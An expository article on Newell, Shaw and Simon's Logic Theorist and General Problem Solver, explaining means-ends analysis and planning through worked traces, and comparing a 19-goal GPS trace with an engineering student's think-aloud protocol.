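# Newell and Simon's simulations of puzzle-solving and chess as a model of human thinking

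## What the programs were and what they were meant to explain

Between 1955 and the early 1970s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote computer programs that proved theorems in logic, solved puzzles and chose chess moves. They offered these programs as theories of human thinking. To succeed as a simulation, a program had to solve a problem by the same steps as a person, not just get the right answer. To check the steps, the researchers asked people to talk aloud while solving the same problems, then compared what they said with the program's printed record. The project was early work in both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology.

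### Newell, Shaw and Simon

Simon (1916–2001) was a political scientist and economist who studied how people in organisations make decisions. From 1949 he taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Newell (1927–1992) studied physics at Stanford, where he took courses with George Polya, a mathematician whose book *How to Solve It* treats mathematical discovery as a craft with rules of thumb. After a year of graduate mathematics at Princeton, Newell joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. Shaw, a former actuary, was a systems programmer at RAND.

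Newell, Shaw and Simon were brought together by a RAND laboratory that ran a full-scale mock-up of an air-defence station and recorded how the crews talked and made decisions. Simon joined as a consultant in 1952. Newell and Shaw used a calculating machine to work out and print simulated radar pictures for the crews to react to. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) recalls that all three learned from this work that a computer could do more than arithmetic, since the marks it printed stood for aeroplanes. In the autumn of 1954, Newell heard Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratory describe a program that learned to recognise letters, and decided there and then to study human thinking by simulating it.

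Newell moved to Pittsburgh in 1955 to work with Simon, while RAND kept paying him. Shaw worked from Santa Monica on RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC. They began with chess, turned to geometry, and then settled on logic. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), they chose logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from a few logical axioms. The treatise's second chapter gave the team a list of theorems to prove.

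### What psychology offered

Behaviourism dominated American psychology in the early 1950s. Behaviourists explained what people do by the stimuli they meet and the responses they have learned to make, and they distrusted, with some reason, any appeal to events inside the head. Early in the century, the Würzburg school in Germany had studied thinking by introspection, giving trained observers small problems and asking them to describe what had passed through their minds. Nobody else could check these descriptions, and psychologists had long since stopped treating introspection as a source of reliable data.

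The Gestalt psychologists opposed the behaviourists. They pointed to cases in which people and apes fail at a problem and then suddenly solve it, with no visible trial and error, and they called this "insight" into the problem's structure. But they did not make clear what steps an insight involves.

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) agreed with the behaviourists that a mechanism can think, but rejected the picture of the brain as a passive switchboard. They proposed a system with a large memory of strategies, any of which a stimulus might trigger. On the whole they felt closer to the Gestalt school, and closest to Otto Selz, a neglected successor of the Würzburg psychologists, and to Adriaan de Groot, who had used Selz's ideas in a 1946 Dutch study of chess players. Selz had described a problem as a gap to be filled by finding some X that stands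 in a given relation to a given thing. A proof problem has this form, since the solver must find a series of statements that stands in the relation of proof to the theorem.

The three added precision to Selz's ideas. Their theory of a piece of behaviour was the program that would produce it, and they compared such a program to the differential equation that describes an electrical circuit. The equation describes the circuit without resembling it, and they likewise did not mean the program to resemble the brain or claim that neurons resemble computer parts. In principle, one could write such programs even if computers did not exist. They used a computer to work out what a program implied because no one can do this reliably by reading it.

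### The Logic Theorist

The first program was the Logic Theorist of 1956. Its problems are similar to school geometry in difficulty and flavour. The program holds some axioms and theorems and searches for a proof of a new expression it is given. The rules of logic allow a great many steps at any moment without specifying which one to take, much as the rules of chess define the legal moves but not which of them are good.

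*Elements* includes a tiny example in which the program has to prove "p implies p", where p stands for any sentence. The program already has the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)". It works backward from its target and tries its methods in a fixed order.

1. **Substitution.** It looks for an axiom or theorem that would turn into the target if one put other terms in place of its variables. It finds nothing similar enough, and the attempt fails.
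2. **Detachment.** If "A implies B" is a theorem, then a proof of A is enough to prove B. From another theorem the program derives "p implies (p implies p)", so a proof of p alone would do. But p may be any sentence, true or false, and has no proof.
3. **Forward chaining.** To reach "a implies c" when "a implies b" is a theorem, it is enough to prove "b implies c". The program has "p implies (p or p)", which leaves it with "(p or p) implies p". That is the axiom, and the proof is complete.

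A fourth method, backward chaining, runs the third one from the other end, and here the program has no need of it.

The search can be drawn as a *search tree*, with the starting problem as a point and each attempt as a line to the new problem it yields. This tree has three branches, two of which lead nowhere. On a harder theorem, every new problem has branches of its own, and the tree soon becomes too large for any computer to search. The program therefore needs *heuristics*, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing success. One of the Logic Theorist's heuristics is a similarity test. Before trying to match a theorem with the target, the program compares simple features of the two, such as how many different variables each contains, and skips the theorem if they differ. In practice, it attempted substitution in only about a tenth of the theorems it held. But the test may discard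 the one theorem that would have worked.

The program can print a *trace*, which lists the goals it set and the steps it took, in order, including failures. The human counterpart is the *protocol*, a word-for-word record of what a person says while solving a problem aloud. Someone trying to prove "p implies p" might say, "Well, p gives me p-or-p, and can I get back from that to p? Yes, that's the axiom." This invented protocol fits the third branch of the trace well but shows no sign of the first two. Either the person skipped those attempts or made them without mentioning them, and much of the later argument about simulation concerns such cases.

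Simon worked through the program by hand on 15 December 1955, before it ran on a computer. In further trials, his wife, his children and some graduate students acted as its components. The JOHNNIAC computer produced its first proof on 9 August 1956. The team then gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia*, in order, and it proved 38 of them. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took up to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

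Two further experiments varied what the program had in memory. It proved Theorem 2.12 in a single step, in about ten seconds, when it had all the earlier theorems, but found no proof with the axioms alone. When the team gave it the axioms and one earlier theorem as a hint, it found a three-step proof after fifteen minutes.

Moews and Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, ran the version of the program that Newell and Simon had published in 1956, which apparently no machine had ever run, and it proved 40 of the 52 theorems. They let it use every earlier theorem, whether or not it had proved it, as they say the team had also done to get the figure of 38. They first had to repair the program. Its substitution routine, for instance, could keep inserting a variable's own replacement into an expression endlessly. The 1956 listing also had no instructions for printing a proof or its steps,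 so Moews added them. By 1958 the team had a version that printed its steps, which was necessary for comparing the program with a person thinking aloud.

### Doing the task and doing it as people do

*Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, a 1958 Social Science Research Council report by Newell and Simon, defines simulation as getting a computer to accept the same inputs as a laboratory subject and produce approximately the same symbolic outputs. How strict this definition is depends on what counts as output. A program that only has to match a logician's finished proof can reach it by any method, but one that also has to match every false start and subproblem must work in something like the logician's way.

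There are two claims here. The first, *sufficiency*, is that a stated set of processes is enough to perform the task. The second is that people use those same processes to perform it. A pocket calculator, for example, can do long division, but no one considers it a model of how a child does it on paper.

*Elements* listed six pieces of evidence that the Logic Theorist solved problems much as people do.

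- It did in fact find proofs.
- Its success depended on the order in which it met the problems, as a student's does.
- It showed what psychologists call "set", a readiness for one kind of response at the expense of others. While it was looking for theorems to use in substitution, it overlooked those that would have served for detachment.
- It showed insight, in that it did its trial and error out of sight and kept the amount within reason.
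- It used simple concepts, since it grouped expressions by their form.
- It broke problems into subproblems, and those into further subproblems.

The authors thought the first item the most important, and it is plainly evidence of sufficiency. They knew the standard objection, that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process", and answered that no other theory of thinking was definite enough to prove a single theorem. The only fully specified alternative was to try every possibility in turn, which they estimated would take hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. This is a good argument against vague theories and brute force, but not against a second selective program that finds the same proofs by different steps. Nobody had yet written such a program in 1958.

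The other five items bear only weakly on process. Any program that reuses earlier results will be affected by the order of its problems. Newell and colleagues called set a natural and unintended by-product of efficient search, because possibilities have to come in some order and the earlier ones get attention first. This is a neat explanation of why people might show set, but a quite different efficient program would show it too, so the similarity is little evidence for the Logic Theorist in particular. Newell and colleagues also pointed out that the appearance of insight depends partly on how much of its record the computer prints.

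A plainer weakness was that the team had not fitted the program to any record of a person at work. They had built it to prove theorems, believing that only humanlike methods would be practicable. *Elements* compared it with general descriptions in the psychological literature because the detailed data did not yet exist. In *Human Problem Solving*, their survey of the theory as it stood in 1970 (a book with the same title followed in 1972), Simon and Newell wrote that there had been "slender evidence" for the claim that the program explained process as well as result, and that its processes differed in important ways from those of people solving similar problems.

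They did keep one likeness that they thought fundamental, which was that the program, like a person, examined few possibilities. A person thinks slowly, more or less one step at a time, and cannot examine many. Brute force on the harder proofs would have meant examining a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long, while the Logic Theorist typically searched a tree of about fifty branches. It succeeded by being selective and made almost no use of the computer's speed. It therefore showed how a slow thinker could solve such problems, but left open which heuristics people really use.

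### The research strategy and its scope

To answer that question the team needed records of people thinking, so in 1957 they began collecting thinking-aloud protocols. They distinguished this method from the older practice of introspection because subjects only had to talk while they worked, not theorise about their own minds. The team treated the talk as behaviour to be explained, like a mark on a test paper.

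Simon and Newell later set out their strategy as a list of eleven steps. At its core is a cycle in which researchers write a program that solves problems people find hard, leaving out powers people lack, such as very rapid arithmetic. They collect the most detailed records possible of people working on the same problems, look for differences as well as similarities, and change the program to fit better. They then do the same for another task, reusing as much as possible from the earlier programs, and eventually build a more general program from what the special ones have in common. Later steps connect the programs with ordinary laboratory experiments on memory and learning, and eventually with the physiology of the brain. *Elements* had reached only the third of the eleven steps. Simon and Newell admitted that fifteen years of hindsight had made the list neater, and that a version from 1955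 would probably have lacked some of the last six steps.

If researchers revise a program until it fits a protocol, the fit is partly their own doing, so a fair test needs a new person or a new problem. The strategy's main protection against this was to widen the range of tasks, because researchers have less room to adjust a program that borrows its parts from earlier ones.

In the summer of 1957, Newell and Simon drew the idea of means-ends analysis from one subject's protocol on logic problems. Means-ends analysis is finding a difference between what one has and what one wants, then looking for an action that reduces it. They built the General Problem Solver around that idea. A year later they were teaching simulation at RAND to twenty social scientists, seventeen of them psychologists. One night in the final week, about a third of the group was still working at one in the morning, trying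 to get programs ready for the JOHNNIAC.

These are the main programs in the story.

| Program | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist | 1955–56 | Proving theorems in logic |
| General Problem Solver (GPS) | From 1957 | Logic exercises and puzzles of several kinds |
| NSS (for Newell, Shaw and Simon) | 1957–58 | Choosing a move in chess |
| MATER | 1966 | Finding forced checkmates in chess |
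| Production systems, programs made of "if this condition holds, do this" rules | About 1967–72 | Puzzles in which letters stand for digits |

George Baylor and Simon developed MATER. A few years earlier, *Trial and error search in solving difficult problems* (Simon and Simon, 1962) had used chess as evidence about how people search through hard problems.

Newell and Simon's scientific claim was much smaller than some of their other statements suggested. In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas, and the two made bold public predictions in 1957 and 1958. In their 1961 paper on the General Problem Solver, however, they offered a theory of how "some humans try to solve some simple formal problems". A formal problem in this sense has exact rules and a definite goal, so anyone can tell whether a step is legal and whether the solver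 has finished. Choosing a career and understanding a joke are not formal problems. Because the theory describes how people try to solve problems, it has to account for their wrong turns and failures as well as their successes. By 1970 Simon and Newell had tested it in detail on three tasks: chess, proofs in logic and the letter puzzles.

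## How the General Problem Solver works

GPS works on problems in which it has one thing and needs to turn it into another. Newell, Shaw and Simon called these things *objects* and the actions that change them *operators*. A saw, for example, is an operator that turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are expressions and the operators are the rules for rewriting them. Newell and Simon first described the program in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, dated 30 December 1958. The three men presented a paper on GPS at a Paris conference the following June, and *Computers and Automation* printed it in July 1959.

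### Differences and what removes them

The Paris paper introduces means-ends analysis with a parent who has to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is one of distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one. This difference is one of communication, which a telephone can remove. The parent treats each obstacle as a new problem and approaches it in the same way as the first.

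This method rests on three assumptions. GPS must be able to detect differences between the current object and the goal object. Each operator must change some features of an object and leave others alone, so that GPS can select operators by what they change. And some differences must be harder to remove than others, so that it is better to work on the hard ones first, even if new and easier ones appear as a result.

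For logic, the designers gave GPS six kinds of difference, ranked here from hardest to easiest:

1. One expression contains a letter that the other lacks. Adding a letter ranks as harder than deleting one.
2. A letter occurs more often in one expression than in the other.
3. The signs differ, as with Q and not-Q.
4. The connectives differ, as with "P implies Q" and "P or Q".
5. The brackets group the letters differently.
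6. The parts come in a different order.

A difference between two whole expressions also outranks any difference between parts of them.

GPS finds a suitable operator by looking in a *table of connections*, which lists the operators that affect each difference. Rule 1 of the logic exercises, for example, turns "A or B" into "B or A", and "A and B" into "B and A". It changes only the order, so the table lists it under differences of order. The designers filled in the table by hand, though they thought it would be easy to write a program that worked out the entries by comparing the two sides of each rule.

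### Three kinds of goal

GPS has three main types of goal, with a method for each.

- **Transform object A into object B.** GPS compares the two. If they are identical, it has finished. If not, it takes the hardest difference and sets up the goal of reducing it. This yields a new object, C, and GPS then sets up the goal of transforming C into B.
- **Reduce difference D between A and B.** GPS looks up D in the table of connections, picks an operator it has not yet tried, and sets up the goal of applying it.
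- **Apply operator Q to object A.** GPS compares A with the form that the operator requires. If A fits, GPS applies the operator and produces the new object. If not, it sets up the goal of reducing the difference between A and the required form.

The methods call on one another, so a single problem can produce many levels of goals, each serving the one above it. All three methods work by replacing a goal with a set of easier ones. The Paris paper pointed out that none of the chess or checkers programs written by then made essential use of this idea.

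GPS records every goal and what it has already tried, so it can return to a goal later and try something else. In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) put these records at 100 to 150 words of memory per goal, and the JOHNNIAC computer had room for only 4,096 words. The team moved the program to larger IBM machines.

GPS needs a way to reject goals, or the stack would grow forever. One safeguard is a *feasibility test*, a quick check that GPS makes before it tries an operator. In logic, the test includes checking that the expression and the rule have the same main connective. If the expression has the form "A and B", for instance, GPS skips the version of rule 1 that swaps the two sides of an "or".

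As a second safeguard, GPS rejects any subgoal that is no easier than the goal it serves. Newell reasoned that a subgoal is meant to solve only part of a problem, so it should be easier than the whole. Similarly, because GPS deals with hard differences before easy ones, he expected the difference it meets after each step to be easier than the one it has just dealt with. But the ranking of differences is only a rough guide to difficulty, so these tests can reject a step that would have led to a solution.

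In a short exercise from the Paris paper, GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It uses rule 1 to correct the hardest difference, the order of the whole expression, and gets "(not-P implies Q) and R". The left-hand parts now differ in their connective. The table lists rule 5 for this difference, which turns "A or B" into "not-(not-A and not-B)". But GPS would first have to change "implies" into "or", the same change it needs the rule to make. That subgoal is no easier than its parent, so GPS rejects it.

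GPS next tries rule 6, which turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B". Applied to "not-P implies Q", the rule gives "P or Q", because two negatives cancel. GPS then uses rule 1 to swap P and Q, which completes the exercise. The 1959 trace has sixteen goals. The version Newell described in 1963 needed only ten, because it skipped rule 5 and no longer counted fitting an expression to a rule as a separate goal.

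### A logic exercise in 19 goals

Newell and Simon's 1961 paper on GPS printed its trace on a harder exercise, which they had also given to a student who thought aloud. GPS has to turn

(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)

into

not-(not-Q and P).

It labels the starting expression L1 and the target L0, and numbers each new expression as it appears. Three rules come into the trace.

- **Rule 8** allows GPS to keep either half of "A and B" and drop the other. It works only on a whole expression, not on part of one.
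- **Rule 7** turns "(A or B) and (A or C)" into "A or (B and C)", or the reverse. In the first direction it merges two A's into one.
- **Rule 6**, which turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B", also works in reverse.

| Goal | What GPS sets out to do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transform L1 into L0 | L1 contains R and L0 does not |
| 2 | Delete R from L1 | The table suggests rule 8 |
| 3 | Apply rule 8 to L1 | Produces L2: R implies not-P |
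| 4 | Transform L2 into L0 | L2 has no Q |
| 5 | Add Q to L2 | Rejected; back to goal 2 |
| 6 | Apply rule 8 to L1, keeping the other half | Produces L3: not-R implies Q |
| 7 | Transform L3 into L0 | L3 has no P |
| 8 | Add P to L3 | Rejected; back to goal 2 |
| 9 | Apply rule 7 to L1 | Both halves need an "or" |
| 10 | Change the connective in the left half of L1 to "or" | Rule 6 does this |
| 11 | Apply rule 6 to the left half of L1 | Produces L4: (not-R or not-P) and (not-R implies Q) |
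| 12 | Apply rule 7 to L4 | The right half still needs an "or" |
| 13 | Change the connective in the right half of L4 to "or" | Rule 6 does this |
| 14 | Apply rule 6 to the right half of L4 | Produces L5: (not-R or not-P) and (R or Q) |
| 15 | Apply rule 7 to L5 | One half has not-R and the other has R |
| 16 | Change the sign of R in the right half of L5 | Rule 6 does this |
| 17 | Apply rule 6 to the right half of L5 | Produces L6, which is the same as L4 |
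| 18 | Apply rule 7 to L6 | The right half needs an "or" |
| 19 | Change the connective in the right half of L6 to "or" | Rejected |

Goal 2 is to delete R, but L2 still contains an R. GPS has picked an operator of the right general kind and accepts the result without checking that the R is gone. It then compares L2 with the target and finds that Q is missing, because the discarded half of L1 held the only Q. GPS ranks adding a letter as harder than deleting one, so it rejects goal 5 and returns to goal 2. It then keeps the other half of L1 and loses the only P, with the same result.

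A person who knows some logic can see that both halves are needed, but GPS compares each result with the target separately, and each seems to lead further from the target.

The next suggestion is rule 7, which would not delete R either but would merge two R's into one. To use it, GPS needs an "or" in each half of the expression, and it gets these one at a time through goals 10 to 14. (Goal 13 is just as hard as goal 10, so at this stage the program evidently allowed ties between successive steps.) The two halves must also share a term, but one now has not-R and the other has R.

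GPS then changes the sign of R by using rule 6 in reverse, turning "R or Q" into "not-R implies Q". This corrects the sign but brings back the "implies" that GPS removed at goal 14, so goal 19 repeats goal 13. GPS rejects goal 19 because it concerns the whole right half of the expression and therefore ranks as harder than goal 16, which concerned a single letter in that half. The program goes back to goals 16, 13 and 10, finds nothing more to try, and the trace ends without a solution.

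Newell's 1963 version compares each new expression with those it has already derived from the same starting point, and discards any repeat. This check should have caught the loop two goals earlier. But it would only have ended the attempt sooner, since one R would have remained even if rule 7 had worked.

### Planning with a simplified problem

Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead. The Paris paper offered a second method, planning, to remedy this, and demonstrated it on the same exercise. When the ordinary method fails, GPS makes a simplified copy of the problem, solves the copy, and uses the solution as a plan for the original.

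The simplified copy leaves out the connectives, the "nots" and the order of the letters. The starting expression, "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)", becomes (PR)(QR), and the target becomes (PQ). GPS simplifies the rules in the same way. Under the simplified Rule 8, a pair can be reduced to one of its members. Rules 1, 2, 5 and 6 no longer change anything, so GPS can ignore them while planning.

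In the original problem, rule 12 combines "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C". In the simplified problem, it combines (AB) and (BC) into (AC), and the solution is then easy to find. GPS uses rule 8 twice, to extract (PR) and (QR), and then combines them with rule 12 to get (PQ).

GPS then carries out the plan on the original expressions:

1. Rule 8 gives "R implies not-P".
2. Rule 8 gives "not-R implies Q".
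3. Rule 12 needs the second expression to end in R, and it does not. Rule 2, which turns "A implies B" into "not-B implies not-A", changes it to "not-Q implies R".
4. Rule 12 now joins the two expressions into "not-Q implies not-P".
5. Rule 6 turns this into "Q or not-P".
6. Rule 5 turns that into "not-(not-Q and P)", which is the target.

The first two steps produce the same expressions that GPS abandoned in the 19-goal trace. This time it keeps both because they are part of the plan. Along the way, it has to add rules that the simplified problem left out, and working out where each one goes takes only a few subgoals.

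This trace has 25 goals, but that figure leaves out some of the work. GPS's first plan used rules 8, 11 and 12, where rule 11 gets B from "A implies B" and A. The plan solved the simplified problem but failed on the real one, and the published trace skips the details of that failure. The paper acknowledged that its examples kept mostly to the correct path and did not properly show how much trial and error there was. The examples therefore show that planning can solve the exercise, but not how much effort it saves.

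There is still good reason to expect planning to shorten the search. Suppose that a solver can choose among ten rules at each step and that a proof takes six steps. There are a million possible sequences. If a plan divides the proof into three problems of two steps each, there are a hundred sequences to consider for each problem, or three hundred altogether. The solver also has to find the plan, and may waste time on bad ones, but many plans can fail before planning takes longer than searching without one.

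### How general the program was

The designers called GPS general because they had separated its problem-solving methods from its knowledge of any particular subject. The core of the program contains the goals and methods and refers only to "objects", "operators" and "differences". For each new kind of task, a person adds a *task environment*, a package of code and data that defines these. In Newell's 1963 version, the core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. The package for logic took up another 2,100 and the one for a river-crossing puzzle 900.

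At that stage, those were the only two complete packages. The *Computers and Automation* article had included a second subject, trigonometry, with a 33-goal proof that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1. But Newell noted in 1963 that the team had worked through this proof only by hand and had not yet run the task on GPS. The proof showed that the methods could fit another subject, but it was a rather mild test because trigonometry is also a matter of rewriting formulas by fixed rules.

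The river-crossing puzzle was a better one. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank.

Newell described each position with two lists, one for each bank. If the left bank has two missionaries, two cannibals and the boat, and the right bank has one missionary and one cannibal, the lists are MMCCB and MC. The operators are boat trips. There are ten, because the boat can carry five different combinations of one or two people in either direction. To move one missionary and one cannibal to the right, the program checks that both and the boat are on the left, then moves the three letters to the other list. If any of the three is missing, it reports a difference, which GPS can try to reduce by making another trip first.

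A logic rule turns an expression of one form into an expression of another. A boat trip in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle does not fit this pattern, so Newell had to write a separate routine for carrying out the trips. Another routine checked whether a bank was safe by pairing off its missionaries and cannibals. He made it possible to choose which banks the program checked, because people sometimes overlook one.

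Newell also changed how GPS moved through the problem. In logic, the students could see all their earlier results on a blackboard, and GPS could likewise go back to any earlier expression. In the river puzzle, people moved physical pieces and could see only the current position. For some runs, Newell therefore replaced the program's top-level routine with one that worked only from the latest position and undid any move that turned out to be unsafe. He wrote this routine in fairly general terms but had not tried it on any other task. The change made GPS a better model of a person at the puzzle, but it meant that the new task needed a new top-level routine as well as a new package.

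The widest test came in *GPS* (1969), a 297-page book by George Ernst and Newell that grew out of a 1966 thesis at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Ernst and Newell gave a revised version of the program eleven kinds of task:

- missionaries and cannibals
- a father and two sons crossing a river in a small boat
- the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs from peg to peg
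- a monkey that has to move a box to reach some bananas
- turning over three coins until they all show the same side
- measuring out an amount of water with jugs of other sizes
- crossing each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, which is impossible
- continuing a series of letters
- working out the grammatical structure of a sentence
- integration in calculus
- proofs in predicate logic, which deals with statements about "all" and "some"

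The eleven problems cover an impressive range for one set of methods, but all of them are formal, and a person had to put each one into a form that GPS could use.

Newell's 1963 guide shows how much work this could involve. It explains how one might add trigonometry to the program, using the package for logic as a checklist. That package has eighteen entries, and Newell thought that trigonometry would need eleven of them. A person would have to supply:

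- a way of writing the objects, with routines to read and print them
- the operators
- the differences, with a routine to detect them
- a ranking of the differences by difficulty
- the table of connections
- various tests of whether two expressions are the same or similar, and whether an operator is worth trying

Some of these could be borrowed from logic. Even so, Newell wrote that adding a task required "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". He expected to find mistakes of principle as well as ordinary bugs once the program ran.

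Some of the choices were difficult. The minus sign, for instance, can mean subtracting one quantity from another or making a single quantity negative. Either reading works in ordinary algebra, but the choice affects how GPS reads expressions and which operators it needs. The program could not make such choices itself or learn the tricks of a subject, such as the advice in trigonometry to turn everything into sines and cosines. Newell had picked trigonometry as an easy example because it was similar to logic, and he expected chess or an unfamiliar puzzle to be much harder to put into a form that GPS could use.

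## The program's steps compared with one student's spoken thoughts

In the same 1961 paper, Newell and Simon printed what an engineering student said while working on the same exercise, and they checked his remarks against the 19 goals in the program's trace.

### The student at the blackboard

The student faced a blackboard with the starting expression on the left and the target on the right. He did not know that this was a problem in logic. To him the signs for "and", "or", "implies" and "not" were dots, wedges, horseshoes and tildes, and his job was to turn one string of marks into another using twelve rules. Nine of the rules rewrite a single expression, and the other three combine two expressions that the solver already has. Rule 10, for example, joins A and B from separate lines into "A and B".

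The student had practised applying the rules but had done only one other problem of this kind. Newell and Simon believed that intelligent college students commonly have the methods GPS used, and that people use them when they know no special technique for a problem. The student was therefore a more suitable person to compare with GPS than a logician, who would have known special techniques.

The student told the experimenter which rule to apply and to which expression. If the step was legal, the experimenter wrote the result on the board with the rule's name beside it, so the student did not have to write anything and the board listed the steps he had chosen. The experimenter had also asked him to talk aloud as he worked, and Newell and Simon used a transcript of everything the two said as their protocol. Ericsson and Simon later proposed, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), that people who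 think aloud put into words whatever they are attending to in short-term memory.

### What would count as a match

GPS does not produce English, and its goals did not include talking about the exercise while solving it. Newell and Simon therefore ignored the wording of the student's remarks and compared their content with the program's trace. If the program worked as the student did, anything he said about the task should have a counterpart at the right place in the trace.

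Newell and Simon called their test one-sided but exacting. They did not require the student to mention every step in the program's trace, since a person surely does many things while solving a problem without mentioning them or even being aware of them.

The test is exacting because the student's remarks are so specific. When he rejects a rule because it would lose a certain letter, he names the rule, the letter and the reason, and the program's step at that point has to match all three. A program that tried everything would easily pass a one-sided test like this, since any remark would have a counterpart somewhere, but that is not much of a worry here because the trace contains only nineteen goals. A more serious limit is that the test cannot show whether the student took the steps he did not mention.

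This is how the opening of his protocol lines up with the trace.

| What the student said or did | What GPS did |
|---|---|
| Wanted to eliminate one side of the expression with rule 8 | Goals 1–3: set out to delete R and tried rule 8 |
| Remarked that it looked too complicated to work with first | Nothing |
| Decided against rule 8, because it would eliminate either the Q or the P | Goals 4–8: kept each half in turn, found a letter missing each time, and gave up |
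| Looked for a way to get rid of the "implies" in both halves, found rule 6, and hoped to apply rule 7 afterwards | Goals 9–14: tried rule 7, found that both halves needed an "or", and used rule 6 on one half and then the other |
| Saw that rule 7 almost applied, but that one R needed a "not" | Goals 15–16: found that one half had not-R and the other had R, and set out to change the second |
| Said that he should have used rule 6 on the left side only, and asked for that instead | Goal 17: used rule 6 in reverse on the right half |
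| Began to apply rule 7, then saw that an "implies" was in the way | Goal 18: found that the right half needed an "or" |
| Scanned the rules for a way to change the R, found none, and said he was lost | Goal 19: rejected; went back to earlier goals and found nothing more to try |

### Where the two agree

The student never asked the experimenter to apply rule 8. He tried it in his head, saw what would be lost, and dropped it. Newell and Simon thought it would be hard to express the program's steps more clearly than the student did in his remark. They also argued that if nothing like those steps had been going on in him, it would be hard to explain why he made the remark.

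That is a strong argument against theories in which people pick rules at random or out of habit, because they don't explain why the student mentioned Q and P. It is weaker against a theory in which he looks at the target but works differently from GPS. He could have noticed that the target needs both letters and that they are in different halves of the starting expression. He could then have ruled out rule 8 without imagining either result and comparing it with the target. His words fit this account about as well as they fit the program's.

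The episode with rule 7 is longer, and the agreement is in some ways more impressive. Both the student and GPS found that the "implies" signs stood in the way, and both chose rule 6 to remove them. Both then found that the two R's had different signs. The signs had differed from the start, but neither had taken account of this while the connectives were wrong. GPS ignored it because GPS ranks a mismatch in a whole half of the expression above a mismatch in a single letter. The trace thus offers a reason for the student's odd behaviour in preparing the expression for rule 7 with some care and only afterwards noticing a plain obstacle to using it.

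It is less clear why the student wanted to use rule 7. GPS chose it because the table of connections linked it to dealing with the surplus R's. The student never mentioned wanting fewer R's, and spoke of getting rid of the "implies" signs before he mentioned rule 7. The target has no "implies" signs, so he may have wanted to remove them to make his expression look more like the target, and thought of rule 7 along the way. Under the rules of the test, his silence about the R's does not count against the program, but the protocol does not confirm this part of the explanation.

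Newell and Simon also pointed to some very small details. Either R could be changed to match the other, and both the student and GPS decided that the one on the right was wrong. Newell and Simon traced this to a habit of reading from left to right, in which the solver takes the first R as the standard and judges the second against it. This habit can affect the work for some time, because it determines which half the solver works on next. They saw the same habit in the rule 8 episode, where the student spoke of losing "the Q or the P". Keeping the left half loses the Q and keeping the right half loses the P, so someone who tried the halves from left to right would name the letters in this order.

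These details are some evidence for the model, since a vague theory would be unlikely to predict them. But most people who read English will work from left to right, whatever method they use to solve problems. The second case has an even simpler explanation, because Q also comes before P in the target.

### Five things the program did not explain

Newell and Simon concluded that the program accounted for everything the student said and did about the task in this stretch, with five exceptions, some of which they considered more serious than others.

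Unlike the student, GPS made no distinction between work done in the head and work done on the blackboard. The student tried rule 8 only in imagination but had the experimenter apply rule 6. GPS produced a new expression in each case and stored them all in the same way. The difference matters for a person, who can look again at an expression on the board but has to remember one worked out in the head. Asking the experimenter to apply a rule is also a kind of commitment.

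GPS also had no model of how a person looks through a sheet of rules. The student said he was looking for a way to remove the "implies" signs, then that he didn't see one, and then that rule 6 would do it. GPS looked up the difference in its table and got a list of suitable rules, so it could not overlook a rule and then find it, as he did. Newell and Simon considered both shortcomings general and fixable, but they did not yet know how well the improved program would explain the data.

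The third exception was that the student handled some things together that GPS handled one at a time. He rejected both forms of rule 8 in one remark, where GPS needed separate goals for each. He also asked for rule 6 on both halves at once, while GPS changed each half separately. He may have gone through the cases separately and reported them together, but Newell and Simon thought the fit would be better if GPS could handle such pairs as one compound item. They had a fairly clear idea of how to add this. It made no striking difference to this exercise, but they expected that it might in others.

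Simon and Newell later held that people search one step at a time, and reported that no behaviour observed in the laboratory seemed to require a rapid search of separate parts of a problem at once. On this view, the grouping means that the student ran one search and treated "both halves" as a single thing to think about, rather than running two searches side by side.

The fourth exception was the student's remark that the expression looked too complicated to work with first. Nothing in the program's trace corresponds to it. Perhaps the student only meant that the expression was too big to take in at once. One remark was not enough evidence to decide, and Newell and Simon left it unexplained.

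The student's remark, which had looked like a minor mismatch between the program and one person, pointed to a kind of evaluation that GPS lacked. By 1970, Simon and Newell could report that people proving theorems often decline to go on from an expression because it is "too complicated to work with". They interpreted this as a judgement, made by looking at the expression alone, that it is an unpromising place to start. GPS chose what to do by comparing an expression with the target or with the form a rule required, and an expression's complexity by itself did not count against it.

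### "I should have"

Newell and Simon took the last exception most seriously. The board now read "(not-R or not-P) and (R or Q)", and the student wanted to change the R to not-R. Given the same expression, GPS used rule 6 in reverse on the right half, but the student said he should have used rule 6 on only the left side to begin with. He went back to the starting expression and had the experimenter apply the rule that way.

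GPS and the student both arrived at the same expression, "(not-R or not-P) and (not-R implies Q)", but GPS did so by taking another step forward, while the student decided that an earlier step had been a mistake. A test that compared only the results would have counted this as a perfect match.

Newell and Simon explained this by suggesting that the student may have thought of rule 6 as a way to change the sign, just as GPS did, and then realised that using it in reverse would only undo what he had just done. Applying a rule and immediately taking it back would have looked foolish. Correcting the original step made more sense and gave him the same expression.

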